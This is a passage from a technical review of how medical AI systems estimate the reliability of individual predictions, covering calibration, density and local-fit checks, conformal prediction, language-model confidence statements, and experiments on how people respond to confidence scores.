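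The problem also arises with real data. Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained classifiers on 15 standard datasets, some of them medical, and called a set of scores risky if its ratio exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation. The models' raw confidences were risky on six datasets. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, increased this to 11, and on ten of those the ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1. Platt scaling, another common method, reduced the number from six to three. Calibrated scores would sometimes exceed the one-standard-deviation threshold by chance, so three out of 15 is not alarming, but chance can't explain the result for isotonic regression.

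Isotonic regression replaces the confidence scores in each range with the accuracy observed in that range. If every prediction in the top range happened to be correct in the recalibration data, later predictions in that range get a score of exactly 1. A developer could cap the scores to avoid the most extreme values, but the cap would be a guess about how often such predictions fail.

*MLHNet-Lung* describes a less extreme case, a classifier for lung CT images. Its ECE was 0.041, and its confidence discriminated well, averaging 0.963 for correct predictions and 0.475 for wrong ones. Six wrong predictions still had a confidence above 0.70. Even calibrated predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong one time in ten, so these errors don't show that the classifier was overconfident. In the highest bin, accuracy was slightly above average confidence. But a doctor looking at one of those six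 images could not have told from the score that the prediction was wrong.

### The Local and Credible Predictive Values

Cabitza proposes two measures that turn a model's confidence into an estimate for a single case. The Local Predictive Value (LPV) is the share of earlier predictions with similar confidence that were correct. For the tumour patient, the hospital would look up past predictions with confidence near 0.89 and count how many were correct. If 36 of 40 were correct, the LPV would be 0.90.

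With few neighbours, the LPV has the same weakness as isotonic regression. If only five past predictions had a confidence close enough to 0.89, and all five were correct, the LPV would be 1.0, which would suggest the model cannot be wrong about this patient. But a model that is right 85% of the time would get all five right about 44% of the time.

The Credible Predictive Value (CPV) corrects for this with Bayesian statistics. It starts from a prior, an estimate made before looking at the neighbours, and updates it with their outcomes. Cabitza uses the model's global predictive values as priors. The positive predictive value is the natural choice for a positive result.

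The following calculation is an illustration and uses a standard form of prior, a beta distribution. The numbers and the weight of the prior are invented and do not come from Cabitza's paper. Suppose the positive predictive value is 0.85 and the hospital gives it the weight of 20 cases, as though it had already seen 17 correct predictions and three wrong ones. Adding the five correct neighbours gives

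(17 + 5) / (20 + 5) = 22 / 25 = 0.88.

The method also gives a distribution of plausible values around that estimate. In this example, 95% of the distribution lies between about 0.73 and 0.97. A doctor who saw that range would know that the evidence is thin, which they couldn't tell from the 1.0 or the 0.88 alone.

The prior matters less as the number of neighbours grows. If 30 out of 50 neighbours were correct, the LPV would be 0.60 and the CPV would be (17 + 30)/70, or 0.67. If three out of five were correct, the LPV would also be 0.60, but the CPV would be 0.80. The higher CPV is sensible if the two errors were bad luck, but if the model really is weak at this level of confidence, the adjustment hides the weakness until more cases arrive. The CPV also depends on the weight chosen for the prior. With five out of five neighbours correct, it would be about 0.93 if the prior counted as five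 cases and 0.86 if it counted as 100.

Cabitza tested both measures on benchmark medical images and found that large gaps between them identified cases where the local evidence was insufficient or misleading. It might therefore be better to show doctors both measures than only the adjusted one. Flater (2019) warns in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems* that both Bayesian and conventional methods estimate predictive values poorly when a sample contains very few positive results, so using a prior does not make up for a lack of data.

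A related adjustment did well in a more recent test. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) estimated how often AI systems that interpret chest X-rays agree with reference labels, separately for each hospital and type of finding. A method that combines local counts with a prior learned from the data had a lower calibration error than the paper's own, more elaborate method in 23 of 24 settings. However, in three of the six combinations of model and hospital data, almost any method worked well once 200 labelled cases were available. The test grouped cases by hospital and finding, whereas Cabitza groups them by level of confidence.

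### Which cases count as similar

The main objection to the first premise is the reference class problem, which is that the 0.7 depends on which cases count as similar. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so no later test could confirm that the "positive" was 70% correct. The table lists a few groups a hospital could form from the invented test set of 200.

| Comparison group | Predictions | Correct | Share correct |
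|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
| Positive predictions | 100 | 85 | 0.85 |
| Positive, confidence 0.80–0.98 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| Positive, confidence 0.88–0.90 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Positive, same make of scanner | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |

All five shares accurately describe groups in the test set that resemble this patient in some way. Defining the group by every known characteristic at once would shrink it until it contained only this patient. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Local calibration* that it is in general impossible to measure the reliability of an individual prediction.

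One proposed compromise is the local calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy among predictions with similar confidence and similar patient features, giving more weight to more similar cases. Suppose three earlier patients have similarity weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the model was right about the first and third. The weighted accuracy is (1 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.60, compared with 0.67 if all three counted equally. If the model's confidence was 0.89 in each case, it was too confident by 0.29 for patients like these.

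A setting called the kernel width determines how quickly the weights fall as patients become less alike. According to *Local Calibration* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, a very small width leaves almost nobody but the patient, while a very large one includes the whole population. Researchers have to choose a width in between, which gives them enough cases to estimate a frequency but makes the result depend partly on their choice. Luo and colleagues found that adjusting scores this way made them more accurate and improved decisions on image and tabular data.

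Later work suggests that the comparison does need to include features. Kobalczyk (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, reports that the calibration of twelve language models varied with the kind of input, and that corrections based on confidence alone worked less well where the errors were systematic. The same problem could affect the LPV, which also groups cases by confidence. If the tumour classifier were right 98% of the time on one scanner and 70% on another at the same confidence, patients from both would get the same LPV, somewhere between those two figures. Methods that check whether a patient resembles the training data, or how well the model did on similar training cases, are meant to detect such differences.

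But adding features makes reliability harder to estimate for unusual patients. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, note that predictions tend to be worse calibrated where data are sparse. Patients with a rare combination of findings therefore most need a separate reliability estimate, but have the fewest similar patients to base it on. Widening the group would add cases, but they would be less like the patient in question.

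In response to a similar worry about risk predictions, Barreñada and colleagues argue that using a model to make decisions can still be justified if it benefits patients as a group. Suppose 100 women have a predicted risk of 0.3 and 30 of them turn out to have cancer. Operating on all of them treats 30 cancers and means 70 unnecessary operations, which is well within what a surgeon who operates at a 10% risk threshold accepts. The surgeon doesn't need to know any woman's "true" risk for this to be a good policy.

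The same reply works for reliability scores when all the plausible comparison groups lead to the same decision. If a biopsy is worthwhile at 10%, every row in the table supports it. If a treatment requires 80%, the decision depends on whether the doctor considers the scanner relevant, and twenty cases are too few to establish whether it is. Even if the scanner made no difference and the true rate were 0.85, a group of 20 would contain 14 or fewer correct predictions about 7% of the time. But a doctor who sees "14 of 20 on this scanner, 85 of 100 overall" could ask for a scan on a different machine before starting treatment, while a score of 0.7 alone wouldn't show that the scanner might be the problem.

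## How reliability scores are computed

A model's own confidence can serve as a reliability score with no extra computation. In a neural network, this number comes from a final step called softmax. The network gives each diagnosis a raw score, and softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With two diagnoses, a lead of two points becomes a probability of 0.88, and a lead of five becomes 0.993. Nicora and colleagues cite this rapid growth as a reason networks tend to give high probabilities even to wrong answers.

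Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The review by Nicora and colleagues includes work in which wrong predictions usually had lower probabilities than correct ones, which would make confidence good enough for filtering. *MedJev* (2026), an evaluation of a medical decision model, supports this, since accuracy on tests of medical knowledge and diagnosis generally rose when the researchers kept only the predictions with the highest probabilities. But confidence is least dependable when patients differ from the training data, because calibration then gets worse along with accuracy. In a simulation, Nicora and colleagues moved part of one class away from the training data and measured uncertainty from the model's own probabilities. Most of the misclassified points in that part were rated reliable.

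### Density and local fit

Nicora and colleagues therefore estimate reliability without using the model's confidence. They combine two principles that Saria and Subbaswamy set out in a 2019 tutorial. Under the density principle, the new patient must resemble the training patients. Under the local fit principle, the model must have been accurate for the training patients most like the new patient.

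To apply the density principle, they go through the patient's attributes, such as age or a blood result, one at a time. For each attribute, they find the training patients at the borders of their class (here, people with tumours or people without) and check whether the new value falls outside those borders. The score is

*d* = 1 − *m*ₓ/*m*,

where *m* is the number of attributes and *m*ₓ is the number that fall outside. If the tumour patient has ten attributes and three fall outside, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. This 0.7 means that 70% of the attributes look familiar. It isn't a probability, and predictions for such patients might be right 95% of the time or 50%.

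Because the method treats attributes separately, it can miss unusual combinations. A height of 1.90 metres and a weight of 45 kilograms may each lie within the training range even if no training patient had both.

For the local fit principle, Nicora and colleagues calculate the model's accuracy on the *k* training patients closest to the new one. In the simulation they required at least 75%, so a prediction would fail if the model had been right about only seven of ten neighbours. The result depends on *k* and on how the developer measures distance, for instance whether a ten-year difference in age counts as much as a doubling of a blood value. Models also tend to do better on the patients they learned from than on new ones, so accuracy on training patients can overstate accuracy on new ones. Nicora and colleagues allow developers to use separate validation patients instead, which avoids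 this problem.

A prediction has to pass both the local fit check and the density check. Local fit is not enough by itself because even a patient unlike anyone in the training data has nearest neighbours, and the model may have been right about all of them. Density is also insufficient, since people with and without tumours can have similar test results even in a region with plenty of training data.

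Nicora and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict death in hospital using only men's records. They then applied it to 893 other men and 2,273 women. The table compares their method with a measure of the forest's uncertainty.

| Group | Survivors, correct | Deaths, correct | False alarms | Missed deaths |
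|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 2,658 | 31 | 30 | 447 |
| Density and local fit: reliable | 1,416 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Density and local fit: unreliable | 1,242 | 23 | 30 | 437 |
| Uncertainty: reliable | 2,010 | 0 | 0 | 129 |
| Uncertainty: unreliable | 648 | 31 | 30 | 318 |

With density and local fit, every prediction in the reliable group was correct, although ten of the missed deaths appear in neither group in the published figures. Even if all ten belonged in the reliable group, its error rate would be below 1%. However, the forest missed 447 of 478 deaths, and the reliable group contains only eight people who died, so predicting survival for everyone in it would have been right 99.4% of the time. The method mostly picked out patients at low risk, which is useful but much easier than recognising when a difficult prediction is correct.

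The uncertainty measure accepted 129 predictions that missed a death. It also accepted 67% of all predictions, compared with 45% for density and local fit, and a stricter threshold would probably have reduced its errors. Of the predictions that density and local fit rejected, 73% were correct, so calling them "unreliable" would mislead a doctor who takes the word to mean "probably wrong". The absence of women from the training data made little difference to the share of predictions that passed, which was 44% for women and 47% for men. That may be reasonable, because the forest's predictions were only slightly worse for women.

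### RelAI

Comparing a new patient with the training patients requires the training patients' records, which a hospital that bought the model may not have. RelAI, a tool by the same research group, uses two additional models instead of the records. *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm.

The density check uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a patient's data and then reconstruct them. Developers train it only on the training patients, so it should reconstruct similar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly. The mean squared error measures the difference between the *n* original values and their reconstructions:

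MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Suppose a patient has three values, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The error is (0.01 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.017. The patient would pass with a threshold of 0.02 and fail with one of 0.01.

The local fit check takes four steps:

1. The developer adds random noise to the training patients to create many synthetic ones.
2. For each synthetic patient, the developer finds the *k* nearest training patients and calculates the original model's accuracy on them.
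3. The synthetic patient gets the label "reliable" if that accuracy reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
4. The developer trains a second classifier to predict these labels.

The hospital then needs only the autoencoder and the second classifier. Peracchio and colleagues cite evidence that large autoencoders can memorise their training examples, which helps the check but may weaken the case that the check protects privacy. A new prediction counts as reliable if it passes both checks, so the doctor sees a label of reliable or unreliable rather than a probability.

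The thresholds determine how many predictions the doctor can use. In their simulation, Peracchio and colleagues set the error threshold at the 98th percentile of the validation errors, so about 2% of ordinary patients would fail. They used five neighbours and an accuracy threshold of 0.85. With five neighbours, accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%, so the model had to be right about all five. A threshold of 0.80 would have allowed one mistake, so a small change to a setting can change whether the same prediction counts as reliable.

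The simulated test data included 1,200 points from a shifted distribution. The density check flagged 938 of them (78%), and the rest lay in a region that also contained training points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes, was 0.856 for reliable predictions and 0.682 for unreliable ones. This gap was about three times as large as with the uncertainty measure (0.769 and 0.710) or the group's earlier border method (0.782 and 0.730). The classifier still missed 26% of the positive cases among the predictions that RelAI labeled reliable.

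The clinical test is less convincing. Peracchio and colleagues predicted whether disability would worsen in people with multiple sclerosis. They trained the classifier on 193 patients who were diagnosed within 500 days of their first symptoms, and tested it on 202 others, 165 of whom had waited longer for a diagnosis. They left the delay out of the data to see whether the autoencoder would detect the difference from other attributes. They used only the density check, with a threshold that every training patient passed.

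The check flagged 140 of the 202 patients. Their median delay was 1,476 days, compared with about 870 days for the 62 who passed, which Peracchio and colleagues take as evidence that the method detects the shift. But at most a quarter of the patients who passed had a delay below 563 days, so roughly three-quarters or more of them were also past the 500-day line, as were roughly three-quarters or more of those who failed. The check therefore did little to separate patients like those in training from the rest, at least by delay.

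The check may have detected other differences. People from towns made up 81% of the patients who passed and 41% of those who failed, and all five non-Caucasian patients failed. Flagging patients who were poorly represented in the training data could protect them, but it would also leave them with less help from the model. The classifier did considerably better on the patients who passed, and Peracchio and colleagues also report higher accuracy for reliable predictions in the version they published in 2025. So the check was useful for finding errors, although it's unclear what it detected.

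### Disagreement with a second model

Another approach is to build an alternative model from the same data and see where its predictions differ from the original model's. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020) did this for the GRACE score, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency.

They needed only summary statistics from the training data. For patients who died and patients who survived, they took the average of each attribute and how the attributes varied together, and used these to simulate at least a million patients of each kind. They put the simulated patients through GRACE and compared how often each risk estimate occurred in the two groups. Combining this with the overall death rate gives an alternative estimate, and the unreliability score is the distance between the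 two:

*U* = |*P*(death | *ŷ*) − *ŷ*|

Here *ŷ* is the GRACE estimate. Suppose it is 0.40, a value 15 times as common among simulated deaths as among simulated survivors. With a death rate of 7%, the alternative estimate is (15 × 0.07)/(15 × 0.07 + 0.93), or 0.53, and the unreliability score is 0.13. Myers and colleagues advise caution when the score is above 0.11, the cutoff for the most unreliable 1% of GRACE predictions.

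The researchers tested the score on more than 29,000 patients. In the 1% with the least reliable predictions, GRACE underestimated the risk of death and had much larger errors. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a plain-language account of the study, describes GRACE's performance in that group as close to random guessing. An existing alternative, the trust score, compares a patient's distance from training patients with and without the outcome. GRACE's errors in the trust score's least trusted 1% were much like those in other patients. The results were weaker for a model of stroke in hospital. It discriminated less well in the least reliable group, but the difference in average error could have been due to chance, as only 85 of 16,618 patients had a stroke.

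A low unreliability score is not reassuring, because both models may be wrong in the same way. The formula uses the patient's attributes only through *ŷ*, so two patients with the same GRACE estimate get the same unreliability score, even if one is far more unusual. The score is therefore more a check on certain levels of predicted risk than an assessment of an individual patient.

More recent work looks for groups of patients on whom models disagree. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared a random forest with a logistic regression on more than 250,000 critical care admissions. The two models disagreed consistently about patients with cardiac diagnoses. They seemed to disagree more about a narrower group, defined by age as well as cardiac diagnosis, but that group was too small for a firm conclusion.

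### Finding groups with low confidence

MED3pa, a method from 2025, estimates confidence in a medical model's predictions for individuals and for groups. According to the med3pa software documentation, a regression model estimates confidence for each patient. A decision tree then sorts patients into profiles, such as women over 70 with low blood pressure, and estimates confidence for each profile. A third estimate combines the two. Hospitals can use the tree to see which kinds of patient the medical model handles badly, whereas an individual score comes with no explanation.

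The method also shows how performance changes as the model withholds more of its least confident predictions. *Predictive Performance Precision Analysis in Medicine* tested it on four datasets, one of them simulated. In internal validation, keeping only the most confident 93% of predictions raised sensitivity by 14.3% and the AUROC by 5.1%.

Such gains can be misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the model detects 70 of them. If it withholds 70 predictions, including 12 of the 30 cases it missed and none of the 70 it detected, its sensitivity rises from 70% to 80% (70 out of 88), even though it hasn't detected any more patients. Withholding helps those 12 people only if it leads a doctor to examine them more carefully.

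A tree also has to find the right groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) applied a related method to clinical risk models and found that most groups with unusual performance were defined by three or more attributes. A hospital that checked age, sex and blood pressure separately could easily miss them.

### Five methods on the same patients

Most of these methods come with their own tests, which makes them hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025) tested five of them on the same data from an Indonesian hospital. A logistic regression used laboratory results, age and sex to predict whether patients would receive inpatient or outpatient care, with 73% accuracy. The researchers repeated the test ten times, holding back 442 patients each time.

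Two methods grouped the training patients into clusters and gave a high score to anyone in a large one. A third counted nearby training patients of the predicted class. The fourth, the interpretable confidence measure, weighed neighbours that supported the prediction against neighbours that opposed it. The fifth multiplied three numbers: the number of nearby training patients divided by a target of nine, the share of them whose true class matched the prediction, and the share for whom the model made the same prediction. With six neighbours, five with a matching true class and all six with the same prediction, the score would be 6/9 × 5/6 × 1 = 0.56.

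The table gives the average error rates and numbers of cases in the outpatient class, which was the larger one.

| Method | Error, score 0–0.1 | Cases | Error, score 0.9–1.0 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 30% | 299 | 24% | 25 |
| DBSCAN clustering | 28% | 214 | 26% | 63 |
| Nearby patients of the same class | 33% | 56 | 21% | 127 |
| Interpretable confidence measure | 36% | 212 | – | 0 |
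| Density and local fit | 39% | 65 | 8% | 25 |

The clustering scores were almost useless, since predictions with the highest scores were wrong nearly as often as those with the lowest. Scores based on density and local fit did much better. Their 8% error rate also compares well with the error rate of about 20% for predictions in the model's highest confidence range.

But few patients benefited, because only about 70 of the 442 predictions scored above 0.8, and only two or three of those were in the inpatient class. The score was also far from a probability. Outpatient predictions that scored below 0.1 were still right 61% of the time, so a doctor who read 0.1 as a 10% chance of being correct would reject many correct predictions. The test covered one dataset and one fairly weak model, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other datasets or models.

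### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, and disagreement between them is a sign of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less compute, runs one neural network repeatedly with a random part of it switched off each time. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* used this method and found an accuracy of 87.4% where the predictions varied least and 66.7% where they varied most, though the second figure comes from only 21 people. Models trained on the same patients can agree and still be wrong. Nicora and colleagues cite research on medical data in which ensembles were good at finding likely errors but less suited to spotting patients from outside the training population.

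Conformal prediction gives the doctor a set of possible diagnoses. The developer checks what probability the model gave to the true diagnosis of each patient in a group that wasn't in the training data. If 90% of the true diagnoses received at least 0.15, a new patient's set includes every diagnosis with a probability of 0.15 or more. For the tumour patient, whose probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11, the set would contain only "tumour". As long as new patients come from the same population, about 90% of the sets will contain the true diagnosis.

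This 90% is an average over patients. If the sets include the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with common presentations, who make up four-fifths of all patients, and for 70% of those with rare ones, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. The guarantee holds, but a patient with a rare presentation has a 30% chance of getting a set that leaves out the true diagnosis.

Even with 90% coverage, single diagnoses can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get the set "tumour or no tumour", which can't be wrong, and 40 get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for ten of them. Coverage is 90%, but a quarter of the single diagnoses are wrong. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that conformal sets met their coverage guarantee in every setting but were informative only when the underlying model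 was accurate.

Some versions control errors separately for each class, which solves part of the problem. *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level* uses a method from this family to measure confidence in each prediction of whether an antibiotic will work. If the uncertainty is too high, the doctor can set the prediction aside until more laboratory results arrive.

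### Confidence stated by language models

Large language models write their answers piece by piece. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that, unlike ordinary classifiers, they don't provide an explicit probability for each diagnosis. Researchers can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but this takes more computation. The easiest option is to ask the model to state its confidence, in words or as a number from 1 to 10.

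Without special training, models' statements of their own confidence are poor guides to accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of models on questions about medical images. All the models were overconfident, and the larger ones were no better calibrated. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models that explained radiology to patients rated their own certainty, and those ratings had a correlation of at most 0.124 with accuracy. The models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence, and the share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

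Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They prepared four versions of each training question by pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original or altered answer options. The model answered each version ten times, and its share of correct answers became the target for its stated confidence on that version. For example, if it was right eight times out of ten with the real image and three times out of ten with the black one, its confidence should drop from about 0.8 to 0.3 when the black image replaces the real one. The table shows the results before and after training.

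| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, average of three tests | 0.416 | 0.155 | 0.549 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2-VL, average of three tests | 0.558 | 0.169 | 0.528 | 0.691 |
| MedGemma, hardest test | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL, hardest test | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

On average, both calibration and discrimination improved. On the hardest test, where the models were right less than a quarter of the time, the calibration error fell sharply but discrimination stayed at chance. The models had become less confident about hard questions in general, but their confidence still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A doctor could treat low confidence as a reason to ignore the model on such questions, but couldn't use it to decide which answers to trust.

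On the easiest test, a rival method that combines answers to several differently worded prompts gave MedGemma an ECE of 0.050, compared with 0.184 for Senoglu and colleagues' method. But the rival method's AUROC was only 0.693, compared with 0.926, because it kept most scores close to the model's average accuracy.

Overconfidence in the underlying probabilities is easier to correct. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, two language models were strongly overconfident on exam-style questions, and adjusting one number, the temperature, removed most of the calibration error. Dividing the raw scores by the temperature before softmax makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the chosen answer. However, withholding uncertain answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

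### How far the first premise holds

Developers can often separate predictions that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely, and checks that don't depend on the model's confidence sometimes do this better than confidence alone. This is enough for a program to warn doctors about some of its predictions. But most of these methods don't produce probabilities, so a doctor who sees a score of 0.7 can't assume the prediction has a 70% chance of being correct.

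A hospital could close part of this gap by running the check on several hundred of its own patients with known diagnoses and reporting how often the model was right in each group. For the intensive care model, the hospital could then replace "unreliable" with "right 73% of the time", which a doctor can weigh against the cost of a further test. The hospital would have to wait for the diagnoses and repeat this when the model or the patients changed.

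The premise is weakest for questions the model can barely answer and for patients with rare findings, who have few similar cases for comparison. For both, a warning that the model has too little information is easier to justify than a precise score.

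## How people respond to reliability scores in controlled experiments

A score that separates right predictions from wrong ones is useful only if people use it to make better decisions. Most experiments that test this use members of the public, because researchers can recruit hundreds of them and choose tasks in which they control how often the AI is wrong.

### Trust that follows the score without better decisions

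In one of the early tests, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*) asked 72 people to predict whether someone in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight attributes such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use a model's. Half also saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals. N came from the model's confidence, which was well calibrated.

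Without the message, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With it, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, though little changed between 50% and 80%. Participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case before seeing the model's prediction showed the same pattern, so they must have been responding to the score itself. This supports the third premise, that reliance follows the score.

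But the final decisions were no more accurate with the message than without it. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. When a low score led people to keep their own answer, that answer was usually no better than the one they rejected. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the model already, so the extra trust changed few decisions.

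Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibrating trust improves decisions only if the person knows things the model doesn't. They tried to create this situation by telling half the participants that their model didn't use marital status, the most informative attribute. This made no clear difference, perhaps because that model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84%). The experiment could also have missed a modest gain from the scores, since it had only 36 people on each side of the main comparison.

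Another nine participants saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction, but no score. Their switching did not follow the model's confidence. This result is consistent with Cabitza and Parimbelli's preference for reliability cues over explanations, although nine people is a very small sample.

Later work found that showing an AI's confidence can make people more or less accurate. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three classifiers. Some participants saw only the classifier's top guess, and others saw its confidence in each category as a shade of green. The shades raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, and cut them by 23%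 with the worst. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the best classifier and 75% with the worst.

With the best classifier, people who saw the shades changed their answers less often but were right more often, which suggests that they were better at choosing when to switch. With the worst classifier, the shades led people to switch more often and made them less accurate. That classifier was also the worst calibrated, so Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not tell whether its accuracy or its calibration was responsible. The shades also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so confidence may not explain the whole effect.

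### Confidence that matches correctness

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) varied how well confidence matched correctness. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice that appeared to come from an AI system and could revise their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles (50%), compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

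Each piece of advice came with high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the confidence matched the accuracy of the advice, so right advice had high confidence and wrong advice had low confidence. On seven puzzles this was reversed. The other five had medium confidence.

| | Confidence matched correctness | Confidence did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +20 points | +2 points |
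| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness rating (out of 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which a person ended up right despite wrong advice or corrected a mistake because of right advice. It also includes cases in which the person and the AI gave the same answer, and the person became more confident in it when it was right or less confident when it was wrong.

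Automation bias here compares how often people switched from a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they corrected it, so a value above 1 means that keeping the wrong answer was more common. The conservatism value of 6.29 is for right advice given with low confidence, which most people whose first answer was wrong did not take.

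Appropriate reliance was 0.43 for medium confidence, close to the 0.49 for high confidence and well above the 0.27 for low confidence. Medium confidence also had the lowest automation bias, at 0.07.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matched cases "calibrated", and confident errors would count as miscalibrated in their experiment. But even a perfectly calibrated real system is wrong in one out of five cases it scores at 80%, so it would produce cases of both kinds. Nobody could tell which kind a case was without knowing the correct answer.

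The matched cases had perfect discrimination, with an AUROC of 1, and the mismatched cases had an AUROC of 0. The experiment shows how valuable discrimination is and how much harm confident errors do, but it can't show how people respond to a calibrated score of 80%. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and recommend that future studies use probabilistic calibration.

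They also suggest that participants sensed the mismatches, because participants rated matched advice as slightly more useful. A simpler explanation is that participants who had solved a puzzle could see when confident advice was wrong.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing calibration in the usual sense. The 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups differed only in the AI's average stated confidence, which was given as a percentage.

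| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People followed the AI more when it stated higher confidence, but they benefited most when its average confidence matched its accuracy. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence didn't match its accuracy, and both groups reported about as much trust as the calibrated group. This is a problem for the second premise, because people believed scores they should have doubted.

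In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three-quarters now recognised that the AI's confidence did not match its accuracy. Participants accepted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and their results did not improve overall. A hospital that knows a score is ten points too high would do better to correct the score than to warn its doctors about it.

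### The case for exaggerating confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people can do better with a score that is deliberately too high. The four tasks were dating paintings, recognising American cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting income. The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and its original confidence was roughly calibrated.

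They first recorded how people changed their answers after seeing the advice. Participants changed their response only about half the time, and often just by moving a little along a confidence scale. The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find a way of altering the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers as accurate as possible. If *p* is the AI's confidence in its answer, the altered confidence *q* satisfies

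ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = α ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β.

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer stays the same.

New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Those who saw the exaggerated confidence were more accurate on nearly all the tasks. In a replication in Britain, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. These results challenge the assumption that an accurate score must also be the most helpful one.

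The likely reason is that people were ignoring advice that was better than their own judgement. In the first round of data, participants working alone judged paintings correctly about 64% of the time, while the advice in the later experiment was right 90% of the time. Anything that made them follow the advice more would probably have helped, even if they became no better at telling good advice from bad. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit grew from 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate to 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate. Exaggeration therefore seems to correct under-reliance in general. A hospital could also try to correct it by showing doctors how the AI's record compares with their own.

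Li and colleagues' results point the other way, since raising average confidence ten points above accuracy reduced the gain from 11.9 points to 7.2. Their AI was right only 70% of the time, so people had more wrong advice to accept. Fregosi and colleagues grant that exaggeration may work as a nudge in simple settings but warn that it could worsen both over-reliance and under-reliance when the stakes are high.

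Exaggerated scores can also lead doctors to accept predictions they should check. If the screen shows 0.96 for a prediction whose reliability is really 0.90, a doctor who checks only predictions scored below 0.95 will accept it without checking.

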